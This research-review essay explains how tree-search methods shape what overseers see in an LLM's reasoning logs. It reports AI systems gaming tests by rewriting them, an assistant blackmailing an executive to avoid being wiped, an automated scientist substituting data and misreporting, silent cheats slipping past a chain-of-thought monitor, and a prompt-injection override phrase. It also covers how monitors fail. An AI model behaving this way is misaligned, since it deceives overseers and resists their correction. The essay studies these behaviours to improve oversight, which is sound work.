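Researchers also differ in what they count toward the budget. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) compares depth-first search, beam search and a policy-guided method under a fixed budget of thoughts. A thought counts twice if evaluating it takes another model call, as it does in depth-first and beam search, so those two could write only 30 thoughts on a budget of 60. The rule is a reasonable way to compare how much each method uses the model, but under it equal budgets don't produce equally long records.

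All the searches in that comparison stop when they expand their first finished state, which saves the computation of finding several and choosing among them. Order can therefore determine the answer even when the search budget is ample. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a depth-first search that tries 13 − 9 = 4 first may return one correct solution, and one that tries 13 − 10 = 3 first may return another. The difference is harmless in arithmetic, but it can matter when the task is to repair a faulty program. Suppose one branch fixes the fault, another rewrites the tests, and the evaluator accepts anything that passes. The search returns whichever it finishes first, so two overseers using different orders could see an honest repair and a dishonest one from the same model with the same seeds.

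Pruning has a similar effect because breadth-first and depth-first programs usually prune by different rules. Take three thoughts at the same depth with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A breadth-first program that keeps the best two drops the third. A depth-first program that prunes only thoughts scoring 0.5 or below keeps the third and may expand it later. The third thought's text appears in both logs, but only the depth-first log could include steps that follow from it.

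### Measured differences between breadth-first and depth-first search

The cleanest measurement comes from *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which ran conventional search programs, without a language model, on 100 harder problems from the Game of 24. Rules generated every possible next step, so the order of traversal could not affect the candidates at a node. Depth-first and breadth-first search both solved every problem, but breadth-first search went through more than twice as many states. This is probably because every solution takes exactly three equations, so breadth-first search has to work through the first two depths before it can complete any solution.

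The ranking of breadth-first and depth-first search reversed when the programs skipped states they had already visited. Different sequences of equations often leave the same numbers, and breadth-first search had been repeating far more work as a result. Skipping repeated states cut the count by 62% for breadth-first search and 15% for depth-first search.

Feng and colleagues compared the traversal orders using language models to write the steps. They used a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for the Game of 24 and the much smaller GPT-2 small for chess endgames. Each search produced several paths, and they used a trained reward model to choose among the results.

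| Test | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, steps from rules (Lin and colleagues) | 100% solved, 3,429 states | 100% solved, 1,623 states |
| The same, skipping visited states | 100% solved, 1,306 states | 100% solved, 1,385 states |
| Game of 24, steps from a model (Feng and colleagues) | 70.9% solved, about 1,600 tokens | 69.1% solved, 962 tokens |
| Chess endgames (Feng and colleagues) | 93.2% won, 854 tokens | 71.0% won, 511 tokens |

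No search order did best on every task. On the Game of 24, the accuracy gap between orders was about seven of the 362 test games, while breadth-first search wrote roughly two-thirds more text. In chess, the gap was 22 percentage points. When the search chose tokens one at a time to raise a reward model's score, depth-first search did slightly better with about a seventh of the computation.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of order. Feng and colleagues' depth-first search discarded low-valued children by a preset ratio, while their breadth-first search kept a fixed number of paths, and the two used different amounts of computation. The chess result is good evidence that the choice of search method can change outcomes a great deal, but weak evidence about how much of that change comes from order.

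Comparing results across papers is harder still, because it partly means comparing different kinds of model. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that the better strategy depends on how varied a model's samples are. It says published breadth-first methods tend to use base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and whose samples vary more. Some published Monte Carlo methods, which it treats as searching for depth, use instruction-trained models.

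Breadth-first search can also use up its budget without finishing. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, report that a pure breadth-first search on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, left 178 reasoning paths without an answer, or about 35.6%. Since 178 is 35.6% of 500, they seem to have counted one path per problem. They explain that the search explored many areas of the tree but often followed none far enough to reach an answer.

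In Ding and colleagues' settings, each node could have four children, and a path could be 16 steps deep. A breadth-first program that keeps every node would write 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 thoughts in the first four depths alone. A depth-first program could reach the sixteenth step after writing 64, four at each step. Ding and colleagues give no matching depth-first figure for unanswered problems, so their result shows that breadth-first search left problems unanswered, but not how many of them another order would have answered. When the search fails this way, an overseer sees a log of many early steps and no returned path.

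### Dynamic Parallel Tree Search

Ding and colleagues designed a search method that changes its traversal order as it runs. They were responding to how often an ordinary tree search jumps between lines of reasoning, which is about 35 times per problem on Math500, including up to three jumps from the best path to a worse one. Jumping makes it hard to run several paths at once on a graphics processor (GPU), because the paths have different lengths and each needs its own stored intermediate results. It also uses computation on paths that are unlikely to lead to the best result. Nodes with low confidence scores led to a suboptimal result 91.3% of the time and were the first to reach the best result only 6.2% of the time.

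Ding and colleagues' program extends several paths in parallel and divides them into two groups. *Exploitation* nodes continue a promising path deeper into the tree. *Exploration* nodes are chosen each round from the pool of unexpanded candidates, highest confidence first. After each round, the program can move paths between the groups. If the best child of an exploitation node scores too low, the program stops extending that path, which they call *Early Stop*. If the best child of an exploration node scores high enough, the program commits to that path, which they call *Deep Seek*.

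The threshold for stopping depends on what the program has already expanded:

θ = λ × (average confidence of the nodes expanded so far)

Here λ is a setting, usually a little below 1. After five paths have finished, the threshold becomes the highest confidence of any expanded node. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the program has expanded two nodes with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.85, so the threshold is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, and a path whose best child scores 0.65 stops. If the two earlier nodes had scored 0.9 and 0.6, the threshold would be 0.60 and the same path would continue. The child's text and score are the same in both cases, so the outcome changes only because the earlier nodes' scores differ.

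The same model working on the same problem can also explore the tree in a different order on a machine with less memory. The program sets the number of parallel paths by dividing the memory left after loading the model by the extra memory the previous round used at its peak. If the model takes 20 GB and the peak was 30 GB, a budget of 80 GB allows (80 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 6 paths, while a budget of 40 GB allows 2.

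On Math500 with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, ordinary Monte Carlo search solved 56.6% of problems in an average of 117 seconds. Running paths in parallel without changing how the program chose them raised that to 58.8%, which Ding and colleagues attributed to trees growing faster and larger. The full method solved 59.2% in 45 seconds, and its best solution came, on average, from about the fourth path to finish instead of the tenth. Raising λ from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of early stops from 15.6% to 41.4%, which cut accuracy from 58.6% to 53.0%. Ding and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics.

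An overseer who switched from ordinary Monte Carlo search to this method would probably see fewer complete alternative solutions in the log and more branches that stop partway, but this would not mean that the model had started to reason differently.

### When the text itself can change

The seed argument depends on the prompt containing only the problem, the thoughts above the node and fixed instructions. Some searches add more to the prompt. In one of Yao and colleagues' comparison methods for the Game of 24, the prompt also included all of GPT-4's previous attempts and an instruction to reflect on its mistakes, for up to ten rounds. With feedback on whether each equation was correct, GPT-4 solved 27% of games, compared with 7.3% when it answered directly. If a tree search did the same, the text at a node would depend on which branches failed before the program reached it.

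Wei and colleagues describe two tree searches that use feedback in this way. RethinkMCTS, a method for writing code, revises failing steps with written feedback, and LLaMA-Berry critiques a complete solution and rewrites it. The argument still holds if a rewrite draws only on the solution directly above it in the tree, because that solution is already on the path. It fails if the feedback comes from a sibling branch or from a trial continuation that the program later discarded. An overseer would then see different text at the same node under different orders, and the returned path might refer to a failed attempt that it doesn't include. Such a reference could be useful as a sign of a discarded branch.

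Removing duplicates can also make order matter. It doesn't if the program only removes repeats among the children of one node, because the same repeats occur in any order. But if the program compares nodes across the whole tree, it keeps the first version it finds and doesn't expand later ones. In the Game of 24, subtracting 9 from 13 and then 4 from 10 leaves the same numbers as doing the second subtraction first, so a program that skips visited states continues only from the sequence it reached first. An overseer would see one branch continue and the other stop, and a different traversal order could swap them. If the program also asks the model to replace each duplicate, the candidates at the node change as well.

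Merging nodes can shrink the record of a search for good. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and Rafique (2026) tested Dynamic Parallel Tree Search and a method that merges nodes with similar meanings, using two Llama models and budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. The merging method reached candidate solutions efficiently, but it permanently discarded unexplored paths and could run out of nodes to expand, after which it could not improve even if much of the budget remained. An overseer therefore can't assume that a search with unused budget has explored every alternative.

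An evaluator that compares nodes doesn't change the generator's prompt, but its result for a node depends on which other nodes are in the comparison. This applies to Yao and colleagues' votes but not to their separate scores. In the three-expansion example, a breadth-first program could put AA, AB, BA and BB to a vote, while a depth-first program that has only expanded A could compare just AA and AB. AA might lose to BA in the first vote but win the second. An overseer would see AA win in one log and lose in the other, with different reasons if the evaluator writes any. This difference wouldn't show that the evaluator had changed its standard, because the two votes compared different sets of nodes.

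The last exception comes from the computer's arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers usually process several requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still vary with the other requests that share it. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed determines the sampler's random draws but not the probabilities it samples from.

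A tiny change in probability matters only when two tokens have similar probabilities. Suppose the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first of two words if the number is below that word's probability. If the probability is 0.500 in one batch and 0.501 in another, a draw of 0.5004 selects different words. A draw would fall between the two probabilities about once in a thousand such choices. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this kind of variation across several models, GPUs and batch sizes. It found a negligible effect for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8, enough to change the generated text when the model samples at random. Tree search normally samples at random because it needs different candidates.

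To save time, servers often store the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This suits tree search because neighbouring nodes share most of their text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with every request sent alone, to rule out the effects of batching, and found that it too can change the output. This suggests that the order of traversal could change the steps the model writes even if both orders send the same prompts. A depth-first program tends to continue from text the server has just processed, while a breadth-first program may return to a branch after the server has deleted the stored calculations.

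In the log, an overseer would see two branches that match word for word until a point where two words were almost equally likely. Everything after that point can differ, because the changed word is part of every later prompt. There is no particular reason to expect these differences to make misbehaviour more or less visible. However, a second run may not reproduce a discarded branch, so saving only the seeds is a poor substitute for saving the text.

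Engineers can remove the effect of batching by using calculations that give the same result for any batch size, but these calculations are slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server working on 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in its normal mode. When just one of the requests needed a repeatable result, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why developers mostly keep such modes for debugging and verification.

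### An experiment that would test the argument directly

No published experiment seems to have compared the text at matched nodes under different search orders. The studies above compare accuracy, time and computation, and differences in these could come from a change in the wording of the steps or a change in which nodes the program reached.

Researchers could test this directly by running breadth-first and depth-first search on coding tasks in which a model sometimes plans to tamper with the tests. They would give each node its own seed, save every prompt and thought, and compare the nodes that both searches expanded, where the problem and all the thoughts above are the same. If the calculations don't depend on batching and no stored results are reused, the new thoughts at those nodes should match exactly. Any mismatch would mean that something from outside the path had entered the prompt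 or the program.

Next, the researchers would switch on one complication at a time: ordinary batching, reuse of stored calculations, removal of duplicates with replacement, and prompts that mention earlier failures. At each matched node, they would sample many continuations from the prompt each order had produced and give them to a monitor without labelling which order they came from. Two breadth-first runs with different seeds would show how much variation comes from chance alone. The researchers would measure whether the monitor flags tampering more often under one order, rather than how much the wording differs, because wording can change a great deal without affecting what a monitor can detect.

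The test would need about 3,800 independent thoughts from each order to distinguish a flag rate of 3% from one of 2%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thoughts sampled from the same node resemble one another, so the number needed in practice would be higher.

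## What do discarded branches tell an overseer?

Most of the warning signs in a search are probably on discarded branches, simply because most of the text is there. Suppose each thought has a 1% chance of containing a warning sign, such as a plan to tamper with a test, and the thoughts are independent of one another. The chance that *n* thoughts contain at least one is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives a 59% chance of at least one warning sign among the 88 thoughts of the breadth-first example, and a 3% chance among the three thoughts on the returned path. Because the path is part of the log, an overseer who reads only the path would see a warning sign in about one in twenty of the runs whose logs contain one.

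The 1% figure is hypothetical. The calculation assumes that the evaluator's choices don't depend on warning signs. If the evaluator gives suspicious thoughts lower scores, the chosen path will contain even fewer of them.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Neighbouring branches share a problem and often most of their earlier text, so a model that plans to tamper at one node is more likely to do so at the next. Suppose 90% of runs contain no warning signs, and in the other 10% each thought has a 10% chance of containing one. The average is still 1% per thought, but now the log contains a warning sign in only 10% of runs and the path in 2.7%. An overseer who reads only the path would catch about a quarter of the runs that contain a warning sign, instead of a twentieth. If every thought in a run contained the sign or none did, the overseer would catch as many runs by reading the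 path as by reading the log. Discarded branches are therefore more useful to an overseer when they differ more from the branch the system returns.

### What resampling shows about causes

No one seems to have measured this correlation in the log of a search. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers created branches by cutting a single chain of thought at a chosen sentence and having the model write the rest again. These branches were not scored or pruned, so each one continued to an answer.

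In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the method on mathematics problems. They picked ten problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations, then compared the final answers the model reached after writing that sentence with those it reached after writing one with a different meaning.

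Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. In an older test, where researchers interrupt the trace and force an immediate answer, calculations seem to matter most because they contain the intermediate results. But an earlier plan may already have made those calculations almost certain to appear, which only resampling the rest of the trace can show.

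*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to study why models resort to blackmail. In its scenario, adapted from earlier work, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a consulting firm. The emails show that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., that only he can stop this, and that he is having an affair. The prompt gives the model a scratchpad for its reasoning and says that no one else will see it.

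The researchers tested four openly available reasoning models: two Qwen models, a version of DeepSeek R1, and a Llama model adapted by Nvidia. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or stating a wish to survive.

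The model may write a deleted sentence's idea again a few lines later, so deleting the sentence once is often not enough. Macar and colleagues looked for the closest match in the new text, resampled from there, and repeated this until nothing similar appeared. The number of rounds is the sentence's *resilience*. They measured the sentence's effect using only continuations that no longer contained its idea.

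Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" lasted only about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category in all four models. Removing them barely changed what the models did. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes, that is roughly the difference between a 50% chance and a 52 to 54% chance. Sentences that planned an action, such as emailing Kyle and threatening to expose the affair, had larger effects. Before the researchers accounted for repeated ideas, all the categories had looked about equally important.

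The resampled branches suggest that the model would have turned to blackmail about as often without the statement about survival. A single trace can't show this, because it contains only one outcome, reached with the statement in place. Someone who read only that trace would see the statement followed by blackmail and would naturally take the statement as the motive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't consider it definitive. They examine only text and outcomes, so they could miss a goal that affects the model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

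Resilience may also affect whether the same text appears on several branches. Plans that strongly affected the outcome tended to come back after the researchers removed them, so in a search they may well appear on several branches, including the returned path. Statements about survival disappeared easily, so they are more likely to appear on one branch and not on its neighbours. If this carries over from single chains to searches, some of the most alarming text that appears only on discarded branches will have little effect on what the model does.

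A search log contains a small version of this experiment, because the children of a node are alternative continuations of the same text. The sample is usually too small to identify causes. With eight independent continuations, an estimate of a 50% blackmail rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 continuations. Most searches also prune branches before they reach an outcome, so the log doesn't show how those branches would have ended.

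In other cases the bias may be spread across many sentences rather than contained in one. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 endings. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had shifted many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A monitor that checks one thought at a time could find nothing wrong with a trace like this, or with 88 thoughts that are all biased in the same direction.

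Comparing many traces can reveal such a lean. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose CVs were identical except for the name. The researchers generated 500 traces for each combination of CV and name. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men, although models in tests like this almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning. An overseer would need a second search with a different name to find this bias, because every branch in a single search log concerns the same candidate.

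### An audit of automated research

*The AI Scientist v2* is a system that takes a research question, runs experiments and writes a paper. It searches a tree in which each node is an experiment, with a plan, a script and the results of running it. The paper it writes describes the winning experiment.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined this system and another, Agent Laboratory, which doesn't organise its experiments as a tree. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and trying many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test result, which they call post-hoc selection bias. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave the auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, first only the finished paper and then the paper with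 the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects caught from the paper | Faulty projects caught with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

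The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found a similar advantage in reading coding agents' chain of thought (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

The 23-point gain doesn't measure the value of discarded branches alone, because the auditor received the code and the records of the reported experiment and the others together, and the projects came from both systems. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the rarer faults by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data and altered the logs to match, which may have made the fault easier to spot than a natural one.

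Post-hoc selection is the most relevant fault for a tree search, because an auditor can recognise it only by comparing the reported experiment with the unreported ones. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 67% of the projects with this fault, up from 32%, while false accusations rose only from 25% to 27%.

An overseer with the code for the returned path could have found some of the other problems without reading the discarded branches. In one test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data of its own, and the papers sometimes left this out. An overseer could have discovered the substitution from the script for the reported experiment.

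Both systems use an internal reward function as the evaluator, to choose which experiment to build on or report. The function's inputs include the results on the training, validation and test data. Researchers should choose a method using the training and validation results, then run it on the test data once, at the end, to measure how well it works on new cases. If the test results help to choose the method, they no longer provide an independent check.

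Luo and colleagues tested which results the reward function relied on. From each of 20 projects they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system chose ten times per project with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones.

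With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best training and validation results 82% of the time and never chose the one with the worst. With the test scores reversed, it chose the best only 31.5% of the time and the worst 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted less. It went from choosing the best 78.5% of the time to 43.5%, and the worst from 1% to 10%. The Al Scientist v2, which uses tree search, was therefore more biased, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the search.

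The reward function often selected an experiment that did badly in validation but very well on the test data, even though that combination should raise suspicion. A paper about that experiment would look like a success. A reader would need to see the four rejected experiments to tell that it had been selected for its test score.

### Searching for unsafe behaviour

An overseer can also run their own search. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that safety tests miss rare behaviour because they usually run an agent only once or a few times per task. If an agent does something unsafe in 1% of runs, an evaluator has a 5% chance of seeing it in five runs and would need 299 runs for a 95% chance.

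The BOA framework explores many of the continuations the agent could have written and labels their outcomes. Within a turn, it extends the text four tokens at a time, with up to ten alternatives at each point. It first tries a range of different openings, then concentrates on the branches that a judge model rates as most dangerous. If a branch contains a working tool call, the test environment runs it and the search continues from the result. BOA drops continuations that are much less likely than typical text of the same length. It works much like a search that solves problems, except that it looks for the worst outcomes instead of the best.

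BOA condenses what it finds into a *safety score*, which Lin and colleagues define as

S = (total probability of the safe trajectories) / (total probability of all the trajectories within the likelihood limit)

A trajectory is one complete sequence of text, tool calls and results. Suppose a search finds three trajectories within its limit. The agent refuses with probability 0.6, asks the user for confirmation with probability 0.3, and deletes the user's files with probability 0.1. The safety score is 0.9, and the search also produces the third trajectory as a concrete example of what could go wrong.

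Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 72 prompts from an existing safety benchmark, using four models of between 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared it with the benchmark's usual method, a single run in which the model always picks the most likely next token. On the prompts where all four models had behaved safely in the single run, Llama 3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88 under BOA, so about 12% of the trajectories explored were unsafe. On the prompts where the single runs had given mixed results, scores ranged from 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.55 for Qwen2.5 32B. Across all 72 prompts, the two best models scored 0.53 and 0.52.

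The score can also show changes in risk that a pass-or-fail result might hide. On seven prompt-injection cases, an instruction to distrust commands in outside material raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.40 to 0.83, while a more general safety warning lowered it to 0.33. When the researchers deleted the attackers' conspicuous phrase about ignoring all previous instructions, the attacks became more effective against every model, and Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 0.42 to 0.09. Lin and colleagues suggest that the phrase triggers refusals the models learned in safety training.

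These numbers can't be read directly as probabilities. The definition weights each trajectory by how likely it is, but the experiments report the unweighted fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. In the example with the deleted files, two of the three trajectories are safe, so the reported score would be 0.67 instead of 0.9. BOA also searches for unsafe trajectories, which tends to lower the fraction further. The experiments are good evidence that a single run can miss unsafe behaviour. However, Lin and colleagues didn't compare BOA with random sampling using the same amount of compute, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the search and how much from looking at more trajectories. On average, a prompt took two to six minutes and 1,100 to 93,000 tokens, depending on the model.

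The score would need adjusting for an agent that runs a tree search itself. BOA explores what the model might write under ordinary sampling, whereas the deployed agent's evaluator would remove some of those continuations and favour others. The agent could be safer or less safe than its generator, so a test of the whole agent would have to include the evaluator and the search program. An overseer also can't treat the share of unsafe branches in an ordinary search log as the probability that the system will behave unsafely, because the evaluator's scores determined which branches the program extended.

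### When a rejected idea matters

A developer could reasonably object that a discarded thought isn't something the system did. Some of the candidates at any node will be bad. If the model proposes rewriting the tests and the evaluator rejects the idea, the search has worked as it should. Treating the proposal as an offence could backfire by encouraging developers to train models not to write such ideas down, a danger Korbak and colleagues warn about.

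The objection is convincing when the evaluator rejected the idea because it was harmful. But an evaluator that scores only the chance of success may reject the same idea because the test files are read-only, and might choose it on a system where the agent can edit them. A program can also leave a thought undeveloped because its budget ran out. The text of the thought is the same in all these cases, so the overseer also needs the score and, if the evaluator wrote one, the reason.

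Discarded branches indicate how much the system depends on its evaluator, even when they cause no harm. Suppose each run generates 88 thoughts, and each thought has a 1% chance of containing a harmful proposal. A thousand runs would then produce about 880 harmful proposals, and if the evaluator wrongly accepts 2% of them, about 18 get through. If a new version of the model makes twice as many, about 35 get through. An overseer who reads only a handful of returned paths would be unlikely to notice that change, but the increase from 880 to 1,760 would be obvious in the full logs.

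The objection is strongest for a branch that consisted only of text. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) gives clear examples from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, with an agent that considers alternative plans before it moves. The published records show where each rejected plan departs from the main one and how the model assessed it. They contain no moves from the rejected plans, because the agent carried out only the plan it had committed to. The rejected plans are evidence of what the model tends to propose, but they had no consequences.

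The case for worrying less about discarded branches is much weaker when a branch ran code or used tools. In The AI Scientist v2, every experiment has run its script before the reward function compares the results. Pruning a branch doesn't undo what it did. A discarded experiment may have overwritten a file, and an agent with access to email may have sent a message from a branch that the program later dropped. An overseer has the same reasons to worry about these actions as about actions on the returned path. Discarded branches can also affect later ones that share their workspace. If one branch rewrites a test and the program doesn't restore it, a later branch can pass the altered test without having fixed anything, and its own reasoning will look honest.

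A failed action can still affect what a model does later. Gerson and Aditya, in a preliminary report from January 2026, studied models playing noughts and crosses against an opponent too strong to beat fairly. The models could pay points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 tried early on to read the opponent's source code but got only an error message. The researchers replayed four runs, sampling 20 continuations with each action in place and 20 from just before it. The failed attempt made later cheating more likely, although it had given the model no useful information. GPT-5 didn't show this effect. In these runs, the failed attempt stayed in the model's context. In a tree search, an attempt on a discarded branch normally drops out of the prompt, so it could affect later steps this way only if the program passed on a record of it.

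A discarded branch can also affect which path the system returns. The AI Scientist v2 evaluates its candidate experiments together, so its choice depends partly on the ones it rejects. Rejected text has a more direct influence in Monte Carlo search, because the score of every rollout counts towards the steps above it. Suppose step A has had four rollouts. Three left the tests alone and scored 0.4 each, while the fourth rewrote the tests and scored 1, so the average for A is 0.55. Step B has an average of 0.5, so the program chooses A and eventually returns a path from A that leaves the tests alone. Without the fourth rollout, A would have averaged 0.4 and the program would have chosen B, but nothing on the returned path shows this.

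With the full log, an overseer can check for this by removing the suspect score and recalculating which step the search would choose. This check is harder when a model considers alternatives within a single chain of thought, because there are no scores to remove. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tested this on games of four-in-a-row by cutting branches out of the written reasoning and having the models choose their moves again. The models wrote out what looked like a deep search, but the deeper branches didn't guide the moves they chose.

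## Does picking the best-scoring path make the visible reasoning misleading?

A returned path can mislead an overseer even when every step on it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, because the evaluator picked that path from many others. If the evaluator tends to score traces higher when they leave something out than when they state it, the returned paths will omit it more often than the model's usual reasoning does.

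### Selection changes behaviour without changing the model

Training and search both look for high-scoring outputs. In their 2025 survey, Wei and colleagues separate the two by what each one optimises. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its average error over many examples. Search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the best reasoning on one problem:

p* = argmax V(p), over the traces *p* that the search explores

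Here V is the evaluator's score. The introductory book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes selection at run time as closely related to reinforcement learning, although no training takes place.

Suppose a model writes two kinds of solution equally often and the evaluator always prefers the first kind. If the program draws four traces and returns the highest-scoring one, it returns the first kind unless all four are of the second kind. The first kind's share of returned traces therefore rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

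For best-of-n, there is a limit on the total shift. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that for any prompt and any number of draws

KL(returned traces ‖ single traces) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The left side is the KL divergence between the traces the system returns and the traces the model writes. The limit is 0.64 for *n* = 4 and 1.84 for *n* = 16, and each doubling of *n* adds less than 0.7.

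The same work extends the result to a method that picks the best of *n* continuations one block of text at a time, much like a breadth-first search that keeps a single node. The limits for successive choices add up, so choosing at every step can move the text further from what the model would normally write. With eight candidates at each of three steps, the total limit is 3 × 1.20 = 3.6, compared with 1.2 for a single choice among eight complete chains.

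*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit and shows that best-of-n raises the average reward and is also safer, in the sense that very poor rewards are less likely. Both results concern the score the program uses to choose. If solutions that cheat score highest, the system can be "safer" by this measure and cheat more often.

The bound also covers all traces at once, so it can't show what happens to one rare property. If a property appears in 2% of traces, a divergence of 0.64 would be enough to raise that to about 32%. But four draws can raise it to at most 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%, and only if the evaluator always scores traces with the property higher. An evaluator that always scores them lower would return one about once in six million runs.

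A small divergence can be just as important. If 8% of traces contain an open statement of cheating, a filter can remove all of those traces with a divergence of only −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.08, well within the limit for four draws.

### Four traces and one monitor

Suppose a model attempts a coding task honestly in 90% of its traces, cheats and admits it in the reasoning in 8%, and cheats without mentioning it in 2%. The program draws four independent traces, and its evaluator scores any cheat higher than an honest attempt, perhaps because cheats pass more of the tests.

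Without a monitor, the system returns a cheat whenever at least one of the four traces cheats, which happens in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of runs. If the evaluator scores both kinds of cheat equally, four-fifths of the returned cheats are stated in the reasoning, so an overseer who reads it would catch most of them.

If a monitor removes every trace that states its cheat before the evaluator chooses, the system returns a cheat only when at least one of the four traces cheats silently, which happens in 7.8% of runs. This cuts cheating by more than three-quarters. But all the remaining cheats are silent, so an overseer who read a thousand returned traces would find no mention of cheating, although about 78 of them cheat.

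The table gives the share of runs that return a cheat as the search gets wider.

| Traces drawn | Any cheat, no monitor | Silent cheat, no monitor | Silent cheat, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 34% | 7% | 8% |
| 16 | 81% | 16% | 28% |

With four traces, the monitor slightly increases the number of silent cheats, because they win some runs that stated cheats would otherwise have won. With 16 traces, the monitored system cheats in 28% of runs, almost as often as the unmonitored system does with four. A developer who widens a search to improve its success rate could lose much of the monitor's benefit without seeing any change in the returned reasoning.

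The bound from Anwar and colleagues depends on how much information the reasoning provides beyond the prompt. In the example, there are 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a single trace cheats. Knowing whether the reasoning states a cheat removes 0.33 of those bits before the filter and none after it. If traces that cheat without saying so otherwise read like honest ones, even an ideal monitor would learn nothing about cheating from the returned path.

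OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model as more monitorable if it states its intention to cheat than if it leaves it out. By that standard, the model in the example is fairly monitorable, since it states its intention in four out of five cheats, but the search system built on it is not if the overseer sees only what the system returns.

The search log still contains the traces that the monitor removed. In a thousand runs, about 284 logs would include at least one stated cheat, so an overseer with the logs would know that the model cheats often. If the four traces are independent, those logs don't identify the runs that returned a silent cheat. In practice, some tasks are easier to cheat on than others, so a run in which the monitor removed a stated cheat probably deserves a closer look.

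Other uses of a monitor can have the same effect. If developers act on the cases a monitor catches, the cases that remain will be mostly those it misses. Baker and colleagues noticed this possibility in their own work at OpenAI, where they used flagged samples to decide which bugs in the training environments to investigate and fix. Fixing those bugs removes the cheats that the model states openly but leaves any silent ones, which training could gradually reinforce. Baker and colleagues considered this pressure very small and had found no evidence of harm from it.

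### What the evaluator rewards

If the evaluator preferred honest solutions, the same search would return a cheating solution only when all four traces cheated, about once in 10,000 runs. Selection by itself therefore doesn't favour cheating or concealment, and its effect depends largely on what the evaluator scores.

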